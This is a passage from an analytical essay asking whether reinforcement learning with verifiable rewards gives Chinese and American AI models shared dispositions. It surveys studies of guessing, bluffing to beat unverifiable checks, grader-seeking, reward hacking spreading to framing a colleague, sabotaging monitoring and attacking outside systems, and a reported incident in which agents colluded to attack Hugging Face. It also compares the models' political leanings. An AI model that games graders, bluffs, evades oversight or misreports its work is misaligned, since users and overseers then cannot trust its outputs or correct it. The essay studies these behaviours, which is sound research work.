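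The smaller Snowdon lost only 1.5 points on the same tests, so the damage is not inevitable. But in the large model, an edit aimed at Chinese political topics also changed how the model handled invented facts and harmful requests. Those behaviors are closer to dispositions than to opinions about China.

### Side effects of training in a value

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied side effects more systematically in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They trained 15 values, one at a time, into eight models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. The values included honesty, empathy, fairness and privacy, along with deception and violence to see the effect on safety.

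The researchers took four existing preference datasets and used a model to label the values in each answer. For honesty, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed honesty, and swapped the preference labels where necessary so that the honest answer was always the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO. The sets ranged from 66,509 pairs for empathy to 637 for violence. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in about 77% of the examples on average, but in 38% for empathy, which they found hard to distinguish from a chatbot's usual manner.

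Arora and colleagues tested the trained models on 6,360 writing requests about 212 political issues. Training in one value led the models to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones. Training in positive values made the models respond more safely to harmful requests. Training in any of the values made the models' language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic (readier to tell users what they want to hear).

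Given the last finding, if two countries trained their models in different values, both models might become more sycophantic. Value-specific training would then create a shared disposition as well as a national difference, although according to the argument, shared dispositions should come from RLVR. This conclusion is tentative because all 15 sets came from the same four datasets, which could partly explain the human-like style, and because none of the 15 values was specifically national.

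### Compute and information

Snowdon used very little compute and had a large effect. Reinforcement learning is often the opposite in one respect: it uses a great deal of compute, but a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. The exact amount depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, learning whether one rollout passed provides, on average,

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits

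A pass-or-fail reward provides 1 bit of information per rollout when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.81 bits when it succeeds 25% of the time, and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. Eight rollouts of a mathematics problem that the model solves 25% of the time therefore provide about 6.5 bits in total. If each rollout has 20,000 tokens, the model has to write 160,000 tokens to get those 6.5 bits.

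Each token in a written example provides −log₂(q) bits, where q is the probability the model assigned to it before training on the example. A token with a probability of 25% therefore provides 2 bits. At an average of 2 bits per token, a 200-token answer about China's political system provides 400 bits.

The difference is also large for whole training runs. Researchers used 64,000 scripted examples to retrain a model to call China a democracy. If each example had 200 tokens at 2 bits per token, the set would have 12.8 million tokens and contain 25.6 million bits. JetBrains' reinforcement learning for Mellum 2 produced about 2 million rollouts, with up to 34 billion tokens in total. If every reward were pass or fail, those rewards would carry at most 2 million bits. The scripted examples would therefore provide about 13 times as much information from less than a two-thousandth of the tokens.

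On this view, a lab's compute figures greatly overstate RLVR's influence, and a modest set of political examples could matter more than a huge mathematics run. A good reply is that some bits matter much more than others. Most of the 400 bits in the example answer concern its wording. The position it takes on China may account for only one or two, and the other 63,999 examples largely repeat them. The single bit from a mathematics rollout records whether the model's whole approach worked, which is what the lab wants to improve.

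A habit can also take very little information to specify and still change a model a great deal. For example, a model that follows the instruction "Guess when you are unsure" will behave differently on a wide range of questions.

This reply answers the objection that RLVR hardly affects a model, but it does not save premise 4. A preference for one political system over another can also be stated as a short instruction. If a few bits of well-targeted training signal can shape how a model reasons, they can shape its politics too, whether they come from a judge's score or a pair of contrasting answers.

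### A surface layer or a small lever?

Perplexity and the Thomson Reuters lab changed Chinese models cheaply, which can be interpreted in two ways. One is that national values are a surface layer, since a lab can remove them and leave the model's mathematical ability intact. The other is that a very small budget can decide how a model behaves on political questions.

Some evidence supports the surface reading. In the first step, Snowdon found a single direction in the model's internal activity that was closely associated with political evasion, and suppressing it did not harm the model's performance in mathematics. This would be hard to do if political behaviour and mathematical skill were thoroughly entangled. R1 1776 gives similar evidence.

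However, the ease of removing national values is weak evidence that they are more superficial than shared dispositions, unless shared dispositions are harder to remove. JetBrains almost entirely stopped Mellum 2 from reasoning aloud in its answers with one change to the reward. That habit was part of how the model reasoned and had nothing to do with nationality, yet it was also easy to change.

Fine-tuning on one subject can also leave traces well outside it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow subjects. They found strong biases in the models' internal activity that revealed the subject of the training, even while the models read the first few tokens of random text. This does not fit the idea that such training has an effect only when someone asks about the subject, though it does not prove that the models behaved differently on unrelated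 tasks.

The second reading fits more of the evidence. Bhatia and colleagues shifted stances on immigration substantially with fewer than 10,000 prompts, and Snowdon gained 34 points on political neutrality for perhaps $1,000 of computation. These are large changes for anyone who wants a model for its political answers. They may not be permanent, but they are cheap enough that a developer can easily repeat them after any other stage of training.

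The order of training may matter more than the amount. When a lab publishes its weights, the last organisation to train the model has the most influence over its political answers, and that organisation may be a company in another country. Outsiders cannot edit private weights, so even a very small amount of value training can stay in place for as long as the lab wants.

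## What dispositions does this training add to every model?

The last step of the argument is that more reinforcement learning strengthens the dispositions national models share. That requires rewards that are politically neutral but still favour certain ways of acting. The main candidates are persistence towards a goal, seeking the score for its own sake, attention to how the grader works, and guessing instead of admitting ignorance.

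### How a pass-or-fail reward favours a habit

Persistence helps a model earn reward whenever another attempt might succeed. Suppose a model solves half of its coding tasks on the first try, and a second approach would solve 40% of the rest. Trying again raises its pass rate from 50% to 70%. Persistent rollouts succeed more often, so training makes persistence more common. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at producing them. It warns that in capable models this reasoning tends to lead to subgoals such as acquiring resources.

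The essay also points out that many motives can lead to the same successful action. One model might repair a program to help the user and another to pass the test, and both would score 1. Two national models could therefore become equally persistent and still differ in ways that appear only outside the training tasks.

A model can begin to seek the score when a test is weak, such as the Fibonacci test that a program passes by storing three answers. But learning to exploit one weak test is narrower than seeking the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about the reward. A model that does seek the score may behave very well, as long as it infers that good behaviour earns it.

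Attention to the grader pays when some tests are weak and others are sound. Suppose a lab's tasks are split evenly between the two. Honest work passes 40% of either kind, while a trick passes every weak test and no sound one. The average pass rates are then:

- honest work on every task: 40%
- the trick on every task: 50%
- a look at the test first, then the trick or honest work as appropriate: 70%

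Training would favour looking at the test first, although nobody at the lab meant to reward it. The same incentive would exist in Hangzhou, Paris or San Francisco, so if the argument is right, models from all three should acquire the habit.

### Guessing and bluffing

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing gives a higher average score than admitting ignorance, however small the chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average.

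Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group guess and four say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one guess is correct, the mean reward is 0.125. The correct guess has an advantage of +0.875 (before any division by the standard deviation), and each of the other seven rollouts has −0.125. The guesses therefore total +0.5 and the admissions of ignorance −0.5. If every guess is wrong, all eight advantages are zero and nothing changes. An admission of ignorance can thus have a negative or zero advantage but never a positive one, which fits Tu and colleagues' finding that models say "I don't know" less often after RLVR.

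A lab can reverse the incentive by subtracting a penalty, λ, for each wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then earns

p − λ(1 − p)

on average from guessing. This is below zero when λ is greater than p/(1 − p), so at p = 10% a penalty of 0.12 is enough to make "I don't know" the better choice.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested such penalties on a small Qwen model that correctly answered about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. The break-even penalty at that success rate is about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, both runs ended with a model that answered almost nothing and falsely claimed not to know. The same problems can therefore teach a model to guess or to claim ignorance, depending on the penalty the lab chooses.

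Their main subject is bluffing, which means making a claim because the checker cannot test it. In one task, the model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. Tests cannot prove that a function is correct, so the model always earns the reward for answering "correct", even when the function is buggy and the answer is a bluff.

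Let b be the payment for the unchecked answer, r the payment for a valid failing input, and p the model's chance of finding one. An honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty should survive when

pr / b > 1

One of the coding models produced a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts. If a valid input and a bluff each received a reward of 1, an honest attempt would receive 0.735 on average, less than a bluff. To make honesty worthwhile, the lab would have to set the reward for a valid input to at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

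Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions that covered code, school mathematics and an artificial logic task. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as an honesty rate of 20% or less. But runs only slightly above 1 often moved towards bluffing first. Half of the functions in the coding task were correct, and training on those made the model more likely to answer "correct" everywhere. The full condition for a single training step allows for this spillover:

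p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on the items where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the relative strength of the spillover. The spillover fades as the model settles on the right answer for the correct functions. On code, 1 + κ started at about twice the break-even level of p̃. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from training, one model recognised 92% of buggy functions after ten steps, compared with 26% when training included them. But by step 30 it was labelling every correct function as buggy. So the mix of tasks can change a disposition even when the checker and the rewards stay the same.

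The model's starting ability also matters, which is a more serious problem for the idea of convergence. On the logic task, three runs from a weaker model ended between 20% and 47% honest. Three more runs used the same rewards but started from a version already trained on fully checked answers, which had raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. These runs ended between 78% and 82% honest. A Chinese lab and an American one could therefore use the same tasks, checks and rewards and still produce models that differ widely in how often they bluff, if their starting models differed in ability.

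A model that bluffs may still internally distinguish true from false. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity on the logic task. In ten models that later collapsed, the classifier still ranked a true case above a false one 92–99% of the time. These models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 200 steps. The researchers also designed the rewards to favor bluffs, so the results predict when bluffing will win but not how many real training tasks allow it.

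### From coding tasks to other behaviour

A habit that a model learned on coding tasks matters to the argument only if it also appears elsewhere. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from a late-2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They taught a model about several reward hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on production coding tasks that could be hacked in those ways. Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved badly on unrelated tests. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* recounts a further result, that certain prompts during training changed how the hacking generalised even when the hacking continued. The spread of such habits may therefore depend partly on how a lab presents the task.

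In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with two sizes each of two open models, OLMo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They used reinforcement learning to train each model on programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses, and trained a control version on the same problems with the weaknesses removed. They then used six tests to measure wider misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system.

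The table shows the results for the version in which models first learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

| Model | Learned to hack | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Misaligned answers, colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, run 1 | Yes | 12.8% | 65% |
| OLMo 3 7B, run 2 | Yes | 10.0% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 32B, run 1 | Yes | 6.3% | 25% |
| OLMo 3 32B, run 2 | Yes | 5.7% | 15% |
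| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The colleague test accounts for most of the effect. Without it, the four OLMo runs would each average between about 2% and 4%. The documents also raised the larger OLMo model's misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, so the later training did not cause all of the increase. The smaller OLMo model's control version drifted slightly towards misalignment even though it could not hack, which makes the 12.8% harder to attribute to hacking.

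In another version, Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway, but the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model became barely more misaligned. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, that model again learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell. Reward hacking can appear without wider misalignment, and whether the two occur together seems to depend on the model.

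At Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) later trained a much stronger model, from the company's Opus class, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems that it had described as real, and elsewhere, to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on building biological weapons. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

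Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving could not earn reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. The habit had spread to situations very different from the original tasks, but only to those that offered a score.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside AI evaluator METR, describes a real case from OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate during a security test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked. The case fits the pattern in the Anthropic experiment, but it cannot show which part of the agents' training was responsible.

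Højmark and colleagues looked for the same motive at several points in one reinforcement-learning run, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on synthetic documents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

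grader gap = comprehension rate in the first copy − comprehension rate in the second

If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if a copy followed the other authority instead.

The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3. It stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than graders against each other. In another test, the model promises not to use a tool and then cannot finish its task without it. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether the documents said graders reward honesty or task completion. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add one of the four dispositions, because it follows a single model through a training run at a major lab. The run aimed to improve capabilities in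 general, so the result cannot be credited to mathematics and code alone.

Narrow training can also change social preferences. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to earn as much as possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. Each player in this game gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, and the model learned to betray. It then behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, and in two further measures of social attitudes. The reward was verifiable because a program can calculate the score, but it directly encouraged selfish play. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the effects of narrow training spread, but provides little evidence about whether neutral mathematics training would make a model selfish.

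Training in cultural values also spreads to subjects it didn't cover. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, using SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning from a reward model. The training always rewarded one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism, and left out all questions about work and family. The models came to favour the trained side almost as strongly on those two subjects as on the others, and they also favoured it when answering in their own words. They became worse at arguing for the opposite side when asked to.

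These results undercut the assumption behind step 5 that checkable training produces dispositions while national training produces only answers on particular topics. A preference for the group over the individual that holds across work, family and free conversation is a disposition. If a Chinese lab and an American lab trained opposite preferences in this way, their models would differ in their dispositions, which should be alike if the argument is right.

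### Habits tied to a context

A model might also learn a habit on coding tasks and show it only on those tasks. The forum post *RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in a given context. A persona here includes values and beliefs, such as the belief that the current environment is a simulation.

Under the proposed mechanism, when a hack succeeds, training strengthens both a general tendency to hack and a narrower tendency to hack in similar tasks. Training on other tasks, where hacking fails or a judge penalises it, counteracts the general tendency. It has much less effect on the narrower one, because those tasks seldom resemble the ones in which it developed. After many rounds of training, the model may hack in long coding tasks but give thoughtful ethical advice in conversation. The post's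 author thinks it possible that no amount of alignment training would fix this if the lab also kept training on tasks that reward misbehaviour.

Anthropic's experimental model fits this account well, since it misbehaved in front of a grader and seemed aligned elsewhere. If the account is correct, national models could share habits as coding agents without becoming more alike in conversations about politics or morality. Step 5 would then hold only for coding agents. A domestic model would still be poorer insurance, because a shared fault in coding agents could affect critical software in several countries at once.

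The author presents no new experiments and calls the idea far from proven. A rival explanation is that the model has a single persona, which works out what each grader rewards and produces it. This more easily explains why o3 became more sensitive to graders as training went on. The author suggests that the model's talk of graders may partly be an excuse that helps it reconcile a hack with its usual character. A commenter on the post objects that reasoning about the grader often raises the score even when there is no misbehaviour to excuse, so training would reinforce it anyway.

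If the rival explanation is right, this training could give national models a shared disposition that makes their stated values diverge. Suppose a Chinese model and a French one both learn to give whatever answer they predict a grader will reward. If the Chinese model predicts that graders will reward describing China as a democracy, and the French model predicts the opposite, the shared disposition will make their political answers differ more reliably. No published experiment seems to have tested this on political questions, but in Højmark and colleagues' tests, the same model behaved in opposite ways depending on what it had learned about its grader.

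### Rates in Chinese and American models

The argument depends on these dispositions appearing at similar rates in models from different countries. No study appears to have been designed to compare them by country, but a few experiments that included models from both China and the United States found differences.

Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap grew far less. This is poor evidence of a national difference, because the Kimi model had not learned to hack as thoroughly. But the results show that similar training can leave two models with very different degrees of the same disposition.

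EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found another difference between model families. The research group built a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned models on some of them and tested the models on the rest. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked the new problems more often whether or not they were prompted to, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when explicitly prompted. With only one family from each country, we can't tell whether the difference came from the country, the company or some detail of earlier training.

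American models also differ widely from one another. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* includes results on tasks where a model can hack only by doing serious harm and evading oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of these tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 hacked fewer than a tenth. Anthropic and OpenAI each have models in both groups, so two models from the same company can differ by more than 40 percentage points. Some of the low rates may be due to models recognising that they were being tested.

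A comparison between countries would have to account for this variation. If Chinese models hacked 30% of such tasks on average and American ones 25%, the five-point difference would mean little beside a 40-point range within single companies. Researchers would need to test several models from each country on the same tasks, both before and after RLVR, since distillation alone can make finished models alike.

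METR has documented dozens of further cases of agents misbehaving at major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These cases make it likely that the problem is common at the frontier, but they do not show how often it occurs, because the number of known cases depends on how closely each company monitors its agents and how much it discloses.

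For now, convergence is an inference from similar training. The inference is fairly strong for guessing, because any lab that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing. It is weaker for seeking the score, which depends on how many faulty tests a lab leaves in its training set and on what else the lab trains. After its own security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since renewed efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage such behaviour, and is expanding its alignment training. If other labs do less of this work, their models could seek the score more than Anthropic's do, even if all of them started with the same kinds of task.

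## Do models from different countries show different values?

If RLVR makes national models alike and country-specific training changes them only slightly, finished models from different countries should agree on most moral questions and differ mainly on subjects their governments care about. Comparisons of Chinese and American models broadly fit this prediction, but they also fit explanations that do not involve RLVR.

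### Twenty models and two surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. The first survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". It measures six values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers to this survey came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

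The second survey consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each asks how justifiable an action is on a scale from 1 to 10, and the actions range from divorce and euthanasia to terrorism. The comparison groups were 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers averaged its ratings. They then adjusted for some people and models giving higher ratings to everything, and calculated how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched each person's. A similarity of 1 means the same pattern, and −1 means the opposite one.

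Suppose a model rates divorce 9, corporal punishment 3 and casual sex 6. An American who rates them 8, 2 and 5 has the same pattern one point lower, so their similarity is 1. The model's similarity to a Chinese respondent who rates them 3, 6 and 3 is −0.87.

To find out whether a model's origin mattered, Haslett and colleagues estimated

similarity = a + b·N + c·M + d·N·M

N is the person's nationality and M is the model's country of origin, each coded +0.5 for China and −0.5 for the United States. A model's similarity to Chinese people minus its similarity to Americans is b + d·M. On the World Values Survey, b was −0.30 and d was 0.03, so this difference was −0.315 for American models and −0.285 for Chinese ones. Both groups of models answered much more like Americans, and the lean was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models. On the moral-foundations survey, all the models again answered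 more like Americans, and d was indistinguishable from zero.

A few questions account for much of the models' lean toward American answers. The models and the American respondents were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits illegally. Chinese models appeared slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American models, the opposite of the difference between Chinese and American respondents. On the moral-foundations survey, most of the lean came from care, which the models and Americans rated much more highly than Chinese participants did.

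The researchers also asked the questions in Chinese and told some models that they were Chinese nationals. On the World Values Survey, matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by 0.042, matching the stated nationality raised it by 0.038, and matching the developer's country raised it by 0.008. The language of the question had about five times as much effect as the developer's country, but no combination removed the American lean.

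### What the surveys leave out

The 19 questions cover personal ethics. Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions on political regimes and security because they had no Chinese responses to compare with. National differences are most likely on those questions, since China requires AI services to reflect "socialist core values" and tests their answers on politics. The result is good evidence that a Chinese model and an American one will give similar answers about divorce, but no evidence that they will agree about one-party rule.

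The main analysis of the World Values Survey also excluded five models, two Chinese and three American, because they refused some questions in all 20 attempts. In the moral-foundations survey, the average Chinese participant's ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese participants. If the survey barely separates the two populations in this respect, it cannot easily show whether a model resembles one more than the other. Even so, every model leaned further towards Americans than the average Chinese participant did.

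Requiring the models to reply with a single number may also have affected their answers. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which forcing yes-or-no answers to political questions changed the results, sometimes substantially. With forced answers, the models also reasoned much more often about what answer was expected.

The study's most important limitation for the argument about RLVR is that many of its models had little reasoning training, so it is a weak test of how heavy RLVR affects values. GPT-4, Yi-34B and Baichuan2, for example, date from 2023, well before labs made RLVR a major stage of training. But the older models also lean towards American answers, so RLVR cannot be the original source of the lean.

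English-heavy pre-training text explains the similarity between Chinese and American models' answers at least as well as verifiable-reward reinforcement learning does. Haslett and colleagues cite estimates that about half the text on the internet is in English, and labs in both countries need as much text as they can get. The researchers also suggest that Chinese labs may have trained on the outputs of American models, and that harmlessness training, which labs everywhere use, could explain the high ratings for care. Any of these three causes could make the answers similar without verifiable-reward training.

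### Studies that find a difference

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). They collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked four models whether they agreed. They used the answers to score each model on six cultural dimensions defined by Geert Hofstede, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 answered in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English. In aggregate, each pair of models followed the pattern found among people in its own country on all six dimensions.

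However, the aggregate includes only statements on which the Chinese and American pairs disagreed. Leaving out every statement on which they agreed guarantees a difference and exaggerates its size. The scores on the full set are much less tidy. On acceptance of unequal power, where scores can run from −2 to 2, they were:

- GPT-4.1: −0.10
- Llama 3: −0.52
- Qwen 2.5: −0.04
- DeepSeek-R1: −0.43

The averages are −0.31 for the American models and about −0.24 for the Chinese ones, a gap of less than 0.1. Two models from the same country differ by about 0.4. On all six dimensions, the two models from at least one country differ from each other by more than the national averages do. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek departs from the Chinese pattern on several dimensions, while Qwen follows it closely.

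The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4.1 were also in Haslett and colleagues' sample. The two studies' results therefore probably conflict more because of their questions and methods than because of their choice of models.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports a narrower difference. The study compared DeepSeek V3 with four Western models on dilemmas whose right answer may depend on how well a country's institutions work, such as whether to pay a bribe, evade tax or expose an employer. In Mandarin, DeepSeek judged these actions more strictly than the Western models did. The effect size was 0.158, which means that a randomly chosen Western rating would be more lenient than a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating about 58% of the time, with ties split evenly.

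DeepSeek and the Western models did not differ reliably on private dilemmas in Mandarin, such as deceiving a friend, and the effect for institutional dilemmas in English was only 0.046. Powdthavee attributes the pattern to content moderation aimed at Chinese-language discussion of corruption and government. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison was exploratory and included only one Chinese model, so it cannot show whether the pattern is specific to DeepSeek or shared by other Chinese models.

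*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) bears more directly on convergence. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to judge 116 short scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and compared their ratings with those of a representative American sample. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the sample's average. They put more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority.

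Kirgis concludes that moral differences grow with capability. The evidence is clearest for differences between models and people. Models that all move in the same direction can become less like the average American without becoming less like one another. Convergence would look like this, but more capable models also tend to have had more data and more training of other kinds, and Kirgis could not identify which stage of training was responsible. The models also did not divide neatly by country. DeepSeek's two models were among those closer to the American average, along with models from Meta and xAI.

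Kirgis's result is consistent with the American lean that Haslett and colleagues found, because a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be far from both. Across all of Haslett and colleagues' conditions, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.43 on the World Values Survey and 0.21 on the moral-foundations survey.

A model's values may also be less stable than they appear in a single survey. Liu, Gu and colleagues compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (2025) and reported fundamental instability in both groups. A small difference between countries on one questionnaire could easily disappear on another.

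### Political questions

The differences are much clearer on politics. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

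CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so the results are not comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The Commerce Secretary announced its DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". CAISI's more recent reports do not test newer models' political answers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards.

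Other organisations also find a strong pro-government lean in Chinese models, but their percentages measure different things:

- Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, asked five Chinese chatbots about false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time.
- The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Only 17–41% of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.
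- DeepSeek-R1 refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on politically sensitive subjects, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026).

A model that refuses every question would score 0% if the test counted endorsed talking points and 100% if it counted refusals. The figures therefore cannot show whether Chinese models have become more or less partisan over time.

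Ozerov's study for Vals AI is more useful for comparing countries, because Ozerov asked recent models from China, the United States and elsewhere the same hundreds of questions. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse, but often endorse official positions. Some are openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the evidence as extensive.

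Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat the party's positions too. In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Most of the models tested, Chinese and American, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov notes that this agrees with a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, which found that when models answer in the language of a country with little press freedom, they tend to favour that country more.

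This language effect is good evidence for the influence of pre-training text. American labs are unlikely to have trained their models to defend Beijing in Chinese, but the Chinese text those models learned from comes largely from a censored internet. The larger effect in Chinese models suggests that their developers either added to what the text supplied or chose different text. The lean can also depend heavily on where and how someone uses the model. Telling the models that they were working for a company in the United States generally reduced it, as did using Chinese models inside software for coding agents.

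### Differences within China

Chen and colleagues published neutrality scores with their model Thomson, and these scores show how much Chinese models can differ from one another. The table gives the scores for seven large models.

| Model | Company | Country | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | China | 91.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | OpenAI | United States | 83.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | United States | 82.8% |
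| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | United States | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | China | 51.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | 31.3% |

The Chinese models average about 52% and the American models 83%, a gap of 31 points. The three American models are within 1.5 points of one another, but the highest and lowest Chinese models are almost 60 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the countries. Most of that range is due to one unusual model, GLM 5.2. Without it, the Chinese models would span only 20 points, and all of them would score far below the American ones.

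Size and version make a difference too. Alibaba's smaller and newer Qwen3.6-35B scored 78.5%, 27 points above the large Qwen model. The small American models in that comparison, Google's Gemma 4 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, scored 91.5% and 92.0%, so the gap between the countries shrinks to about 13 points.

"Neutrality" here seems to depend largely on whether a model answers questions about Chinese politics directly. Snowdon's developers raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 34 points by retraining it to stop evading such questions. A low score alone does not show which way a model leans, and a model that scores high can still have values. GLM 5.2 also served as the judge in other safety tests in the same report. If it graded this one too, it may have scored its own answers too highly.

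Despite these doubts, the scores suggest that Chinese models do not share a single set of values. All four Chinese companies operate under the same national rules, yet one of their models scores higher than the American ones. A buyer worried about political answers would learn more from the company and version than from the country alone.

### Political wording and insecure code

If national training is a thin layer, it should have no effect on technical work. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a 2025 report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible exception. DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code when asked for a program to process financial transactions. When the researchers added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into the program, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid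 code. It still described the result as following best practice.

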